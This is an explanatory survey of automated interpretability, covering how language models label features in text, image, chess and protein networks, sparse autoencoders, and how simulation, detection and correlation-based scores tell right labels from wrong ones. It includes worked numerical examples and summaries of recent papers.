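# Language Model Explanations of Features in Vision, Game-Playing and Biological Models

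## How a language model labels a feature, and what changes when the input is not text

Automated interpretability uses one AI model to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of another model respond to. The model being studied is a neural network, a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into many intermediate numbers and then into an output. Training sets the weights that determine these numbers, but nobody assigns the numbers meanings. For years researchers worked out the meanings by hand, collecting the inputs that raised a given number and looking for what those inputs had in common. A large network has far too many numbers for that. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) instead used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, and many groups have since adopted the approach.

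Most research on language model explanations of features has been on networks that read text. The question of what a feature responds to also comes up for networks that classify photographs, choose chess moves, model proteins or predict the firing of brain cells, where the language model has to describe responses to something other than words.

### Features, and why neurons mix concepts

A feature here is any single number that a network computes on the way to its output and that researchers can track across inputs. Its value on a given input is its activation, and a feature "fires" when its activation is clearly above zero. Text networks split their input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute one activation per token. An image network may compute one per patch of the picture, a game network one per board square, and a protein network one per amino acid. *Understanding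 AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses "feature" more narrowly, for an internal structure that both predicts a concept and influences how the network expresses it. This section uses the broader sense because researchers label these numbers before they know whether the numbers correspond to any concept.

Neurons, the single units that make up each layer of a network, are the most obvious things to label, but many are hard to describe briefly because they are polysemantic. A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to several things with no evident connection, so a short description fits only part of what it does.

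The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates this with a tiny network that has to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts occur often, the network keeps the two most important and drops the rest. When each concept is rare, so that two seldom occur together, it can keep all five as directions evenly spaced around a circle. Suppose the two dimensions are two neurons, and the first direction lies along the axis of neuron 1. The second direction, 72 degrees further round, has coordinates 0.31 and 0.95 on the two neurons, and the third has −0.81 and 0.59. Neuron 2 therefore fires for the second concept and, about 60% as strongly, for the third, even if the two are as unrelated as French cooking and tax law.

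It is still an open question whether this happens in large language models. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as a hypothesis and point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts lie along directions and not along single neurons, then the directions are what one should label, and something has to find them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that does this. It rewrites another network's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, define it as

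$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations at one place in the network for one token. Each row of the matrix $M$ is one dictionary direction $f_i$. The product $Mx$ measures how far $x$ points along each direction, the vector $b$ shifts each result up or down, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The result, $c$, lists the activations of the SAE's features, which researchers then label. The second formula rebuilds $x$ by multiplying each direction by its feature's activation and adding the products.

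In the five-spoke example, suppose the second concept is present with strength 4, so that $x$ is (1.24, 3.80) and both neurons are active. The product $Mx$ is 4 for the second direction, 1.24 for each of its two neighbours and negative for the other two. Adding $b$, whose entries are all −1.24, reduces the neighbours to zero, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only the second feature stays active. Its value is 2.76 instead of 4, a small drawback of the design.

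Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert c\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of all the feature activations times $\alpha$, which the researcher chooses. Every active feature increases this penalty, so the SAE learns to use few. Cunningham and colleagues also fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without switching any features off, by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions to match. The penalty also makes features fire too weakly. Barez and colleagues describe a newer design that drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations.

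Cunningham and colleagues trained such dictionaries on small language models. One feature fires almost only on apostrophes, and when they removed it, the network's prediction that the letter "s" comes next fell more than any other. Two other features fire on apostrophes in other settings, such as "we'll" and "don't". When they replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the network's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. The dictionary therefore misses part of what the layer carries, and even perfect labels for every SAE feature would leave that part unexplained.

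### The 2023 method for text

The procedure of Bills and colleagues works the same way for neurons and SAE features. The researchers run a large body of text through the network and record the feature's activation on every token. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) report in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that the method uses 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each and picks the five with the highest activation on any single token. The explainer, the language model that writes the label, was GPT-4. It received the five excerpts as a list of tokens with the activation beside each one, and returned a short description of what the feature responds to.

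A plausible label may still be wrong, so a second model, the simulator, tests it. The simulator gets the label and some fresh text but not the activations, and predicts the feature's activation on each token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Cunningham and colleagues rescaled activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10 and scored each label on ten fragments, five on which the feature fires strongly and five chosen at random. Among the first few features in one of their dictionaries, the label "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than random guessing would do on average.

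An example with eight inputs shows how such a number is calculated. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that built open-source labelling tools, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If the explainer misses the condition and writes the label "the word 'stop'", the simulator will predict the same high value for every "stop". The activations here are invented, and only the italicised word in each row is scored.

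| Text | Real activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| Please don't *stop* the music | 10 | 8 |
| She won't *stop* calling | 8 | 8 |
| Don't you dare *stop* now | 6 | 8 |
| The bus *stop* was empty | 0 | 8 |
| We had *soup* for lunch | 0 | 0 |
| The *river* froze overnight | 0 | 0 |
| He sold his *car* | 0 | 0 |
| Snow lay on the *roof* | 0 | 0 |

The score is the Pearson correlation. With $a_i$ for the real activations, $p_i$ for the predictions and bars for the averages, the formula is

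$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar{a})(p_i-\bar{p})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar{p})^2}}$$

The real activations average 3 and the predictions average 4. The first row adds (10 − 3) × (8 − 4) = 28 to the top of the fraction, and the next two add 20 and 12. The bus stop row subtracts 12 because its prediction is above average while its real activation is below average. Each of the last four rows adds (−3) × (−4) = 12, which brings the total to 96. The squared differences from the average add up to 128 for both the real activations and the predictions, so the bottom of the fraction is also 128, and the score is 96/128 = 0.75.

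With the correct label, "'stop' after a negation", the simulator would predict 0 for the bus stop, and the label would score 0.97. The gap between the two labels depends heavily on the test inputs. If two of the unrelated sentences were replaced by one about a stop sign and one about a train's last stop, the wrong label's score would fall from 0.75 to 0.43. Predicting the right size does not raise the score. Chen (2026) notes in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that the correlation stays the same when one multiplies all predictions by a positive constant or adds a constant to them, so a simulator that wrote 4 in place of every 8 would also score 0.75. OpenAI's code computes the correlation once over all tokens from all the test excerpts, which is 640 tokens per feature in the set-up of Cunningham and colleagues.

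Bills and colleagues labelled all 307,200 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of labels scored poorly and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. A high score also did not guarantee that a label was accurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons fire on all the texts that fit their label and on no others, and found high error rates even for the labels in which GPT-4 had the most confidence.

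### Detection scoring

Simulation is expensive because the simulator has to produce a number for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that most of this effort is unnecessary for SAE features. Such a feature is zero on nearly all text, so whether it fires accounts for most of its variation. In their alternative, detection, a language model receives the label and a handful of texts and predicts only which texts activate the feature. They estimate that scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each with the open model Llama 70B would cost $588 with detection, $3,600 with the cheapest form of simulation and $18,700 with simulation one token at a time.

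The usual summary of the answers is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating texts the model accepts and the share of other texts it rejects. For the eight sentences above and the label "the word 'stop'", the model would accept all three activating sentences and reject four of the other five, for a score of (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. The same label scored 0.75 under simulation. Detection is easier than simulation because the model does not have to find the word on which the feature fires or judge how strongly it fires.

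In EleutherAI's version, the test set for one feature holds 50 activating texts, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random ones. Sampling the whole range matters because a label that fits the strongest activations may fail on the weak ones. The random texts may not show whether a label distinguishes a feature from similar ones. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reports one published set of labels in which "plural nouns" describes 101 different features, and detection can give all of them a good score. The procedure in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is stricter. Two language models each write labels and test the other's, and the test includes texts on which a similar feature fires but the feature in question does not. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found detection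 the most stable of four scores they compared, though its results still shifted a good deal with the choice of texts and the random draw of examples.

### When the input is not text

When GPT-4 labels a neuron in GPT-2, both models process the same text, though they may split it into tokens differently. The explainer, and later the simulator, is given the words that activate the neuron. An image network, however, receives a photograph as a grid of colour values, and a chess network typically receives a position as a stack of grids, one for each kind of piece. Before a language model can interpret inputs like these, they have to be converted into a form it can use, such as a caption for an image, a line of notation for a chess position or a biological database entry for a protein.

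These translations fail in different ways. A caption leaves out most of the picture. Chess notation can record the position of every piece exactly, but the language model must work out which pieces attack which from a string of letters and digits. The chess network may compute this directly. A database entry covers only what biologists have studied and written down.

The problem remains even when the language model accepts pictures. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label neurons in LLaVA 1.5, a model that reads images and text together. Bills and colleagues had given their explainer words paired with activations, but Xu, Lan and colleagues could not do the same with LLaVA's image tokens, because GPT-4o divides a picture into pieces differently. They first tried numerical codes from VQ-GAN, a program that replaces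 each part of an image with an entry from a fixed codebook. That failed because GPT-4o would have needed far more examples than its prompt could hold to learn what the codes meant. They succeeded by showing GPT-4o the picture itself, covered by a mask that was more transparent where the neuron was more active.

Xu and colleagues used Grounded SAM 2 as the simulator because GPT-4o could recognise what was in an image but could not locate it precisely. Grounded SAM 2 takes a phrase and outlines the matching objects. The prediction is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside it. This suits a label like "lamps" but presumably suits "slightly out of focus" much less, so a neuron with that second label could score badly even if the label is accurate.

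A low score can come from the translation, the explainer, the simulator or the feature, and these sources are hard to tell apart. In an invented example, a feature in an image network fires on evenly spaced vertical bars. Across six test pictures, its activation is 9 on a dog in front of a picket fence, on a radiator and on a piano keyboard, and 0 on a dog at the beach, a bowl of fruit in a kitchen and a snowfield. A captioning program describes each picture, and the explainer and simulator receive only the captions. If every step works, the label is "evenly spaced vertical bars", the simulator predicts 9 for the first three pictures and 0 for the others, and the correlation between predicted and actual activations is 1.

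If the captioning program instead describes the first test picture as "a dog in a garden", the simulator predicts 0 because the caption doesn't mention bars. The score drops to 0.71, even though the label is still right.

The score is also 0.71 if the caption mentions the fence but the explainer makes a mistake. Given captions about fences, radiators and pianos, it writes "things found around the home", and the simulator then predicts 9 for the bowl of fruit as well. Errors of this kind are common enough to measure. Lee and colleagues changed only the layout of the text examples shown to the explainer, and with GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average simulation score rose from 0.17 to 0.21. With GPT-4 the layout made no significant difference, so the weaker explainer had been missing patterns that were present in the examples.

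Even with a good caption and the right label, the simulator can fail. It may not recognize piano keys as vertical bars, and if it predicts 0 for the keyboard, the score is again 0.71. On text, Paulo and colleagues also found that scores depend on the simulator. Identical labels received higher simulation scores on average when Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the predictions than when Llama 70B did. Conversely, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns rather than the quality of the label.

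The last possibility is that the captions, label and simulator are all sound but the feature is polysemantic, firing equally strongly on bars and snow. The label mentions only bars, so the simulator predicts 0 for the snowfield, and the score is 0.71. A label that named both would fix this case, but other features are hard to label by their inputs at all. Paulo and colleagues describe a language model feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple property in common, and its label got a detection score of only 0.6. There may also be concepts that people have no word for, a possibility that both OpenAI and Barez and colleagues allow for.

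The score looks the same whichever part is at fault, so finding the fault means replacing one part at a time. A person can write the captions, then write the label, then make the predictions. If the score is still low, the problem is probably the feature itself. This method only helps when the score is low enough to raise suspicion. Suppose a feature responds to bars, and nearly all the pictures with bars in a collection are garden scenes with fences. If the captions mention the garden but not the fence, the explainer will write "gardens". The simulator will predict well from the same kind of caption, so the wrong label will score close to 1.

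## Which scores can tell a right label from a wrong one

The label "gardens" scores well because of the test pictures. Other wrong labels score well because the scoring formula does not account for their kind of error. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests these formulas. Its framework, NeuronEval, expresses 19 evaluation methods from earlier research, most of them for image networks, each as a calculation on two lists.

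### Two lists and a formula

The first list contains the feature's activation on every input in a test collection, $a_1, \dots, a_n$. The second records how well each input fits the label, $c_1, \dots, c_n$, usually as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The second list can come from people who look at each picture, from a dataset that already records what its pictures show, or from a model. In the 2023 method for text, the second list consists of the simulator's predictions.

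Several formulas need yes-or-no activations, so researchers choose a cut-off and say that the feature fires on, for example, the top 5% of inputs. Let $A$ be the set of inputs on which the feature fires, $C$ the set of inputs that fit the label, and $|A|$ the number of inputs in $A$. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

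Precision is the share of inputs activating the feature that fit the label, and recall is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the feature. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the feature, divided by the number that do at least one. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU.

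Mean activation difference needs no cut-off. It subtracts the average activation on inputs that don't fit the label from the average on inputs that do:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} a_i \; - \; \frac{1}{n-|C|}\sum_{i \notin C} a_i$$

### Two conventions for precision and recall

Under the definitions above, precision and recall measure how well a feature detects the concept in its label. Studies of protein and chess networks use the terms this way. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) describes a protein feature with perfect precision and a recall of 0.011. It never fires outside a type of protein region that is hundreds of amino acids long, but it fires on only two positions within it. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a feature labelled as marking the square a piece will leave has a precision of 88.0% and a recall of 1.7%.

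Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as the predictor and the activation as the truth, so what they call recall is the detector's precision, and vice versa. They call the choice arbitrary and note that it has led to conflicting definitions in the literature. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), a study of labels for language model features, also takes the label as the predictor. It compares the test "do texts written from the label activate the feature?" to precision, but in the detector sense that test measures recall. All figures from here on use the detector sense. IoU, F1 and correlation are the same under both conventions.

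### The pets neuron

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with six pictures, two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron has activation 1 on the dogs and the cat and 0 on the rest, so the right label is "pet". The neuron fires on both pictures that fit the label "dog", so that label has a recall of 1. But only two of the three pictures it fires on show dogs, so precision is 2/3. The first three scores in this table come from the paper, and the mean activation differences are calculated from the formula.

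| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU | Mean activation difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

Precision is the same for "pet" and "animal", and recall is the same for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Only "pet" has an IoU of 1. Mean activation difference ranks "pet" above "dog" and "cat", but it is undefined for "animal" because every picture shows an animal.

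That last success depends on how common pets are among the six pictures. Suppose the collection also contains 994 landscapes without animals, none of which activates the neuron. Precision, recall and IoU don't change, because they don't depend on inputs that neither activate the neuron nor fit the label. Other scores do change, including balanced accuracy, the summary used in detection scoring, which here averages precision with the share of non-activating inputs that don't fit the label.

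| Label | Mean activation difference | Balanced accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.999 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| cat | 0.998 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.71 |

Mean activation difference now scores "dog" within 0.001 of the right label, because the one cat picture that label wrongly excludes barely affects an average over 998 pictures. Balanced accuracy barely penalizes "animal" for wrongly including three pictures, because they are only three of the 997 pictures that don't activate the feature. Correlation still separates all four labels clearly.

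### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two kinds of mistake into tests for any formula. They start with a feature whose correct label they know, such as a last-layer neuron trained to detect one class in an image classifier. The dataset records which pictures belong to that class, so it provides a correct second list.

The missing-labels test changes each 1 in the list to 0 with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow, like "dog" for the pets neuron. The extra-labels test changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s until the list has about twice as many 1s, which imitates a label that is too broad. A good formula should give the damaged list a lower score than the correct one. A drop counts only if it is larger than 0.001 after scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

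They ran both tests on eight sets of features from image and language models. They also simulated ideal features that match a concept exactly and fire on anything from about half of the inputs to one in 10,000. A formula passes if, in both tests, it lowers the score for more than 90% of the real features and more than 90% of the simulated ones. The table gives the averages for the real features.

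| Score | What it compares | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | | | |
| Correlation | both lists, over all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | as correlation, without subtracting the averages | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | precision and recall combined | 93.7% | 99.8% |
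| IoU | overlap of firing and fitting inputs | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| **Borderline** | | | |
| Inverse AUPRC | AUPRC with the two lists exchanged | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| WPMI | a mutual-information score on firing inputs | 95.9% | 58.8% |
| **Fail** | | | |
| Recall | share of fitting inputs that fire | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Inverse AUC | how often a fitting input has a higher activation than a non-fitting one | 52.8% | 100.0% |
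| Mean activation difference | average activation with and without the concept | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | recall, averaged with the share of non-fitting inputs that stay silent | 64.2% | 99.5% |
| Precision | share of firing inputs that fit | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | precision, averaged with the share of silent inputs that don't fit | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC | how often a firing input fits the label better than a silent one | 95.0% | 59.2% |
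| Correlation, top-and-random | correlation on the strongest inputs plus random ones | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Accuracy | share of inputs on which the lists agree | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Spearman correlation | the rank order of the two lists | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| Spearman, top-and-random | rank order on the strongest inputs plus random ones | 80.0% | 59.8% |

Recall failed to penalise the halved list for 54% of features, and precision never penalised the doubled list. Values near 50% are about what chance would produce, because removing half the 1s at random leaves recall unchanged on average but lowers it slightly for some features and raises it slightly for others. On the simulated features, recall stayed at exactly 1, so it never fell.

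Most of the failures come from rare concepts, as in the enlarged pets example. If an ideal feature fires on a fraction $\gamma$ of the inputs, doubling the list lowers balanced accuracy by $\gamma/(2(1-\gamma))$. The drop is 0.056 for a feature that fires on one input in ten, but only 0.0005 for one that fires on one in a thousand. IoU drops by 0.5 and F1 by a third, however rare the feature is. This difference matters a great deal for SAE features, which fire rarely.

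Random damage may not resemble a real mistake such as "animal", so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on an ImageNet classifier, replacing a class with the next broader one in WordNet or with its largest subclass. Some percentages changed considerably, and balanced accuracy rose from 0% to 65% on the broader categories, but the five passing scores all stayed above 90%.

A separate comparison also favoured correlation. The researchers took features with known concepts, scored every pairing of a feature with a concept, and measured how consistently the right pairings scored higher than the wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, correlation averaged 0.88, F1 and IoU each averaged 0.81, recall 0.80, precision 0.67 and Spearman correlation 0.09.

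### Why the strongest inputs are not enough

In crowd-sourced studies, raters have often judged whether a label fits the inputs that most activate a feature. This measures only precision. For the pets neuron, raters would see two dogs and a cat. The labels "animal", "mammal" and "living thing" all fit these inputs, so each would get a perfect score.

Labels for real features go wrong in this way too. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of a language model feature labelled as responding to web development instructions in Neuronpedia, a public collection of labelled features. The feature actually responds to material about the programming language Dart, and texts written to fit the label didn't activate it at all. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an informal check of how common such labels are. The researchers asked language models to turn labels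 into search patterns, then compared the texts that matched each pattern with the texts that activated the feature. For roughly half the features, the two sets were almost identical, with an F1 of at least 0.995. For the other half, the patterns also matched texts that didn't activate the feature, to varying degrees.

Adding random inputs to the top-activating ones rarely exposes a label as too broad, because a random sample seldom contains the inputs that would do so. This mix became common for language models after Bills and colleagues used it in their 2023 method.

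Suppose a feature fires on all 50 pictures of flying birds in a collection of 50,000 pictures, but not on the 50 pictures of perched birds. Over the whole collection, the label "flying birds" has a correlation of 1 with the feature, and the label "birds" has a correlation of 0.71. A top-and-random test with 25 firing pictures and 25 random ones can distinguish the labels only if the random pictures include a perched bird. One picture in a thousand shows a perched bird, so the chance of this is about 2.5%. In the other 97.5% of tests, both labels score 1.

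Oikarinen and colleagues ran simulations with the same sample sizes and got closely matching results. Doubling the list lowered the top-and-random correlation for 93% of features that fire on one input in ten, 23% of those that fire on one in a hundred, and 2.7% of those that fire on one in a thousand.

The effect probably explains an odd result in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. The study tested 300 of the labels with the highest simulation scores, which were calculated from five top and five random text excerpts per neuron. The labels' average F1 was only 0.56. The neurons fired on 64% of the texts that fit their labels, and 50% of the texts on which they fired fit the label. Simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1 among these labels, so it didn't help identify the better ones. However, all 300 had high simulation scores, and such a narrow range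 tends to weaken any correlation.

Detection scoring has the same weakness because it relies on balanced accuracy. If a label is too broad and one text in a thousand fits it without activating the feature, the 20 random texts in EleutherAI's version have about a 2% chance of including such a text. Oikarinen and colleagues found that the harmonic mean of balanced accuracy and its inverse passes both tests on simulated features. But the inverse requires inputs that fit the label, and a test set of activating and random texts may contain few that fit the label without activating the feature.

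### Sampling with a correction

Oversampling the strongest inputs does no harm if the calculation corrects for it. An input that was 20 times as likely to be sampled as in a random draw should count for one twentieth as much. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses this correction, known as importance sampling, to estimate the correlation over all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set. Having three people judge every picture would have cost about $600 per label, so the researchers used a sample that favoured pictures with both a high activation and a high rating for the concept from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. They needed about a thirtieth as many pictures as random draws would have required for the same accuracy.

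The other obstacle was that the raters gave the wrong answer 13% of the time. If one picture in a thousand shows the concept, raters with that error rate would also report it in about 130 of the others. The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule to combine two raters' answers with SigLIP's estimate. This brought the cost to $0.72 per label. In a pilot with five neurons, the estimated correlation was off by about 12% on average.

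The researchers then scored five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. Linear Explanations, which picks the concept from a fixed list that best matches the full range of activations, came first with an average correlation of only 0.19. MAIA, in which GPT-4o runs its own experiments on a neuron, and Describe-and-Dissect, run here with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, both averaged 0.12. The researchers think the methods built on language models scored lower because they look mainly at the strongest inputs and write labels too specific to cover the weaker ones. Looking mainly at the strongest inputs therefore makes labels too narrow, but it also makes scorers miss labels that are too broad. The gap between the methods may be smaller for SAE features, whose strongest inputs should be more representative of the rest.

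### What passing does not prove

Oikarinen and colleagues present the two tests as necessary conditions, and one of the five passing scores, cosine similarity, shows why they are not sufficient. Cosine similarity changes when the same constant is added to every activation, even though the next layer of the network can cancel that constant. In a bird classifier with known concept neurons, adding 1 to all activations cut cosine similarity's success at ranking right labels above wrong ones from 0.90 to 0.04, according to the paper's table (the text reports an even larger fall). Correlation did not change, because it subtracts the averages first.

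Some scores did worse on particular sets of neurons than their averages suggest. On the last layer of a scene-classification network, F1 and IoU detected the halved list for only 57% of neurons, and AUPRC for 84%. Only correlation and cosine similarity stayed above 90% in all eight sets. The results for F1 and IoU may even be slightly too high, because the researchers had used IoU to decide which label was correct in the two sets of hidden-layer neurons.

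F1 and IoU also ignore how strongly a feature fires. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) constructs pairs of labels for 80 artificial features. The labels in each pair match on which inputs activate the feature but differ on which of those inputs activate it more. Any score that uses only yes-or-no activations therefore rates both labels the same. If the real activations are 10, 5 and 0, a label that predicts 5, 10 and 0 gets a perfect F1 but a correlation of 0.5.

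Both tests use a correct list from a dataset, so they don't measure errors made by the simulator or the raters who supply the list in practice. When an image generator makes the test pictures, the list is incomplete, because ordinary pictures that happen to show the concept are marked 0. Evaluators then tend to use scores that change little when labels are missing, and these scores fail the missing-labels test. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), a study of labels for image networks, reports two scores on generated pictures but also reports a simulation correlation.

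*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) applies a similar corruption check to a whole measuring procedure. The procedure must pass both that check and a comparison with random sets of inputs before anyone uses it to read a model's neurons. Seven more checks measure how much the readings depend on factors such as the number and length of the prompts.

As with "gardens", no formula can make up for a test collection that lacks the right inputs. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors* gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears without "Hello" in the collection, even correlation gives the labels "Tom" and "Tom after Hello" the same score. Distinguishing them requires a contrastive example, an input that resembles the activating ones but doesn't activate the feature, such as a sentence with "Tom" and no "Hello".

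## Image networks: writing labels from contrasting pictures

Contrastive examples also help the explainer write the label, before scoring. Suppose a feature in an image network fires on cardboard boxes, but nine of the ten pictures that activate it most show a cat sitting in the box. An explainer that sees only those pictures could reasonably guess "cat". It can rule that label out if it also sees ten pictures of cats without boxes, none of which activates the feature.

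### From fixed vocabularies to experiments

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) produced the first automatic labels for image networks, drawing them from a word list. It introduced Broden, a collection of images with pixel-level labels for objects, parts, materials and colours. For each neuron, the researchers marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5%, then calculated the intersection over union (IoU) between those regions and the regions labelled with each concept. The neuron received the concept with the highest IoU if that IoU exceeded 0.04. Among neurons that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of these labels in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% for labels written by people. The method cannot find a concept that is missing from Broden.

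*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) replaced the list with free-form captions. Its system, MILAN, learned from 60,000 descriptions that people wrote for 20,000 neurons. Given the 15 pictures that most activate a neuron, with the active regions marked, MILAN looks for a phrase that is likely for those pictures but unlikely for neurons in general. This produced labels as specific as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". The researchers also trained a classifier on pictures that often had the class name printed in a corner, then used MILAN's labels to find neurons that respond to text. Deleting 13 of them raised accuracy on pictures with misleading words from 58.8% to 63.7%.

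MILAN did worse on subjects that its training descriptions had not covered. It labeled one neuron "noodle dishes" when the pictures included brass instruments, and labeled a neuron for sea life "similar color patterns". *CoSy* (2024) points out that MILAN needs a specially collected dataset, which limits its use on other tasks.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) needs no annotations. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained to turn a picture and its caption into similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. CLIP-Dissect compares each picture in a collection with 20,000 common English words. It then labels a neuron with the word that fits the pictures that most activate it much better than those that most activate other neurons. It labelled five layers of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, in under four minutes, while MILAN took 56 minutes and Network Dissection more than four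 hours. When the word list consisted of the classifier's own 1,000 class names, it labelled 95% of the output neurons correctly. But the method ignores where in the picture a neuron is active, and it works only on things that CLIP recognises. Oikarinen and Weng say it may fail on astronomical images, for example.

Unlike these methods, MAIA, the language model agent from the crowd-sourced comparison, can test a label by experiment. It generates new pictures or edits existing ones and observes how the neuron reacts. Oikarinen and colleagues paid $65 to label 100 neurons in one network and $116 for 100 in another, and MAIA produced no label for about 30 of the 200 on the first run. At those prices, labelling an SAE with 49,152 features would cost between $32,000 and $57,000. *AnyBottle* (2026) calls MAIA impractical for dictionaries of thousands of features and uses it only on the handful that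 remain after a selection step. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) uses a more fixed procedure, which proposes concepts from pictures that consistently activate a neuron and then tests them by intervention. It reports that its concepts are about 1.5 times as likely to activate their neurons as those from the best earlier method.

### Proposing labels from two grids

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (April 2026) uses existing pictures to get some of the benefit of an experiment. The idea goes back to FALCON, a 2023 method that listed concepts for activating pictures and for similar non-activating ones, then deleted from the first list any that also appeared in the second. Deletion is crude because a shared concept may still be part of the right label. Only about 20% of neurons met FALCON's criteria for being explainable, and the work turned to groups of neurons instead.

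The newer method starts with the pictures that activate a feature most. For each one, it searches the pictures that activate the feature less than average for the one with the most similar CLIP embedding. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) then receives two grids of nine pictures, the first showing activating pictures and the second showing contrasting ones. Its task is to name three concepts, each at most four words long, that are present in every picture of the first grid and absent from the second.

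The researchers compared this with a prompt that shows only the activating grid. They used two generations of the open model InternVL as explainers, each in sizes of 8, 14 and 38 billion parameters, to label 200 SAE features from a CLIP image encoder. The second grid significantly raised the average simulation score for all but one of the models, and the largest gain, over 18%, came from a 38-billion-parameter model. The average number of distinct labels among 600 also rose, from 390 to 529. For one feature, the most activating pictures showed women in various settings. The labels described broad attributes such as human activity without contrast, but named women when the prompt included the contrastive pictures, which showed mostly men.

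### Choosing one label

The new labels join a long list of existing candidates, the class names of the image collection ImageNet-21k, and CLIP embeddings decide which one the feature gets. An earlier method, SemanticLens, averages the embeddings of the activating pictures and picks the text with the most similar embedding. That average includes whatever the pictures happen to share, such as cats. Contrastive Semantic Projection first removes from each picture's embedding $p$ the part that it shares with the embedding $q$ of its contrastive partner:

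$$v = p - \gamma\,(p \cdot q)\,q$$

Both embeddings have length 1, so $p \cdot q$ measures their similarity. The researcher sets $\gamma$ between 0, which subtracts nothing, and 1, which subtracts everything the two pictures share. The method then adds up the results for all pairs, giving more weight to pictures with higher activations, and picks the text whose embedding fits the sum best.

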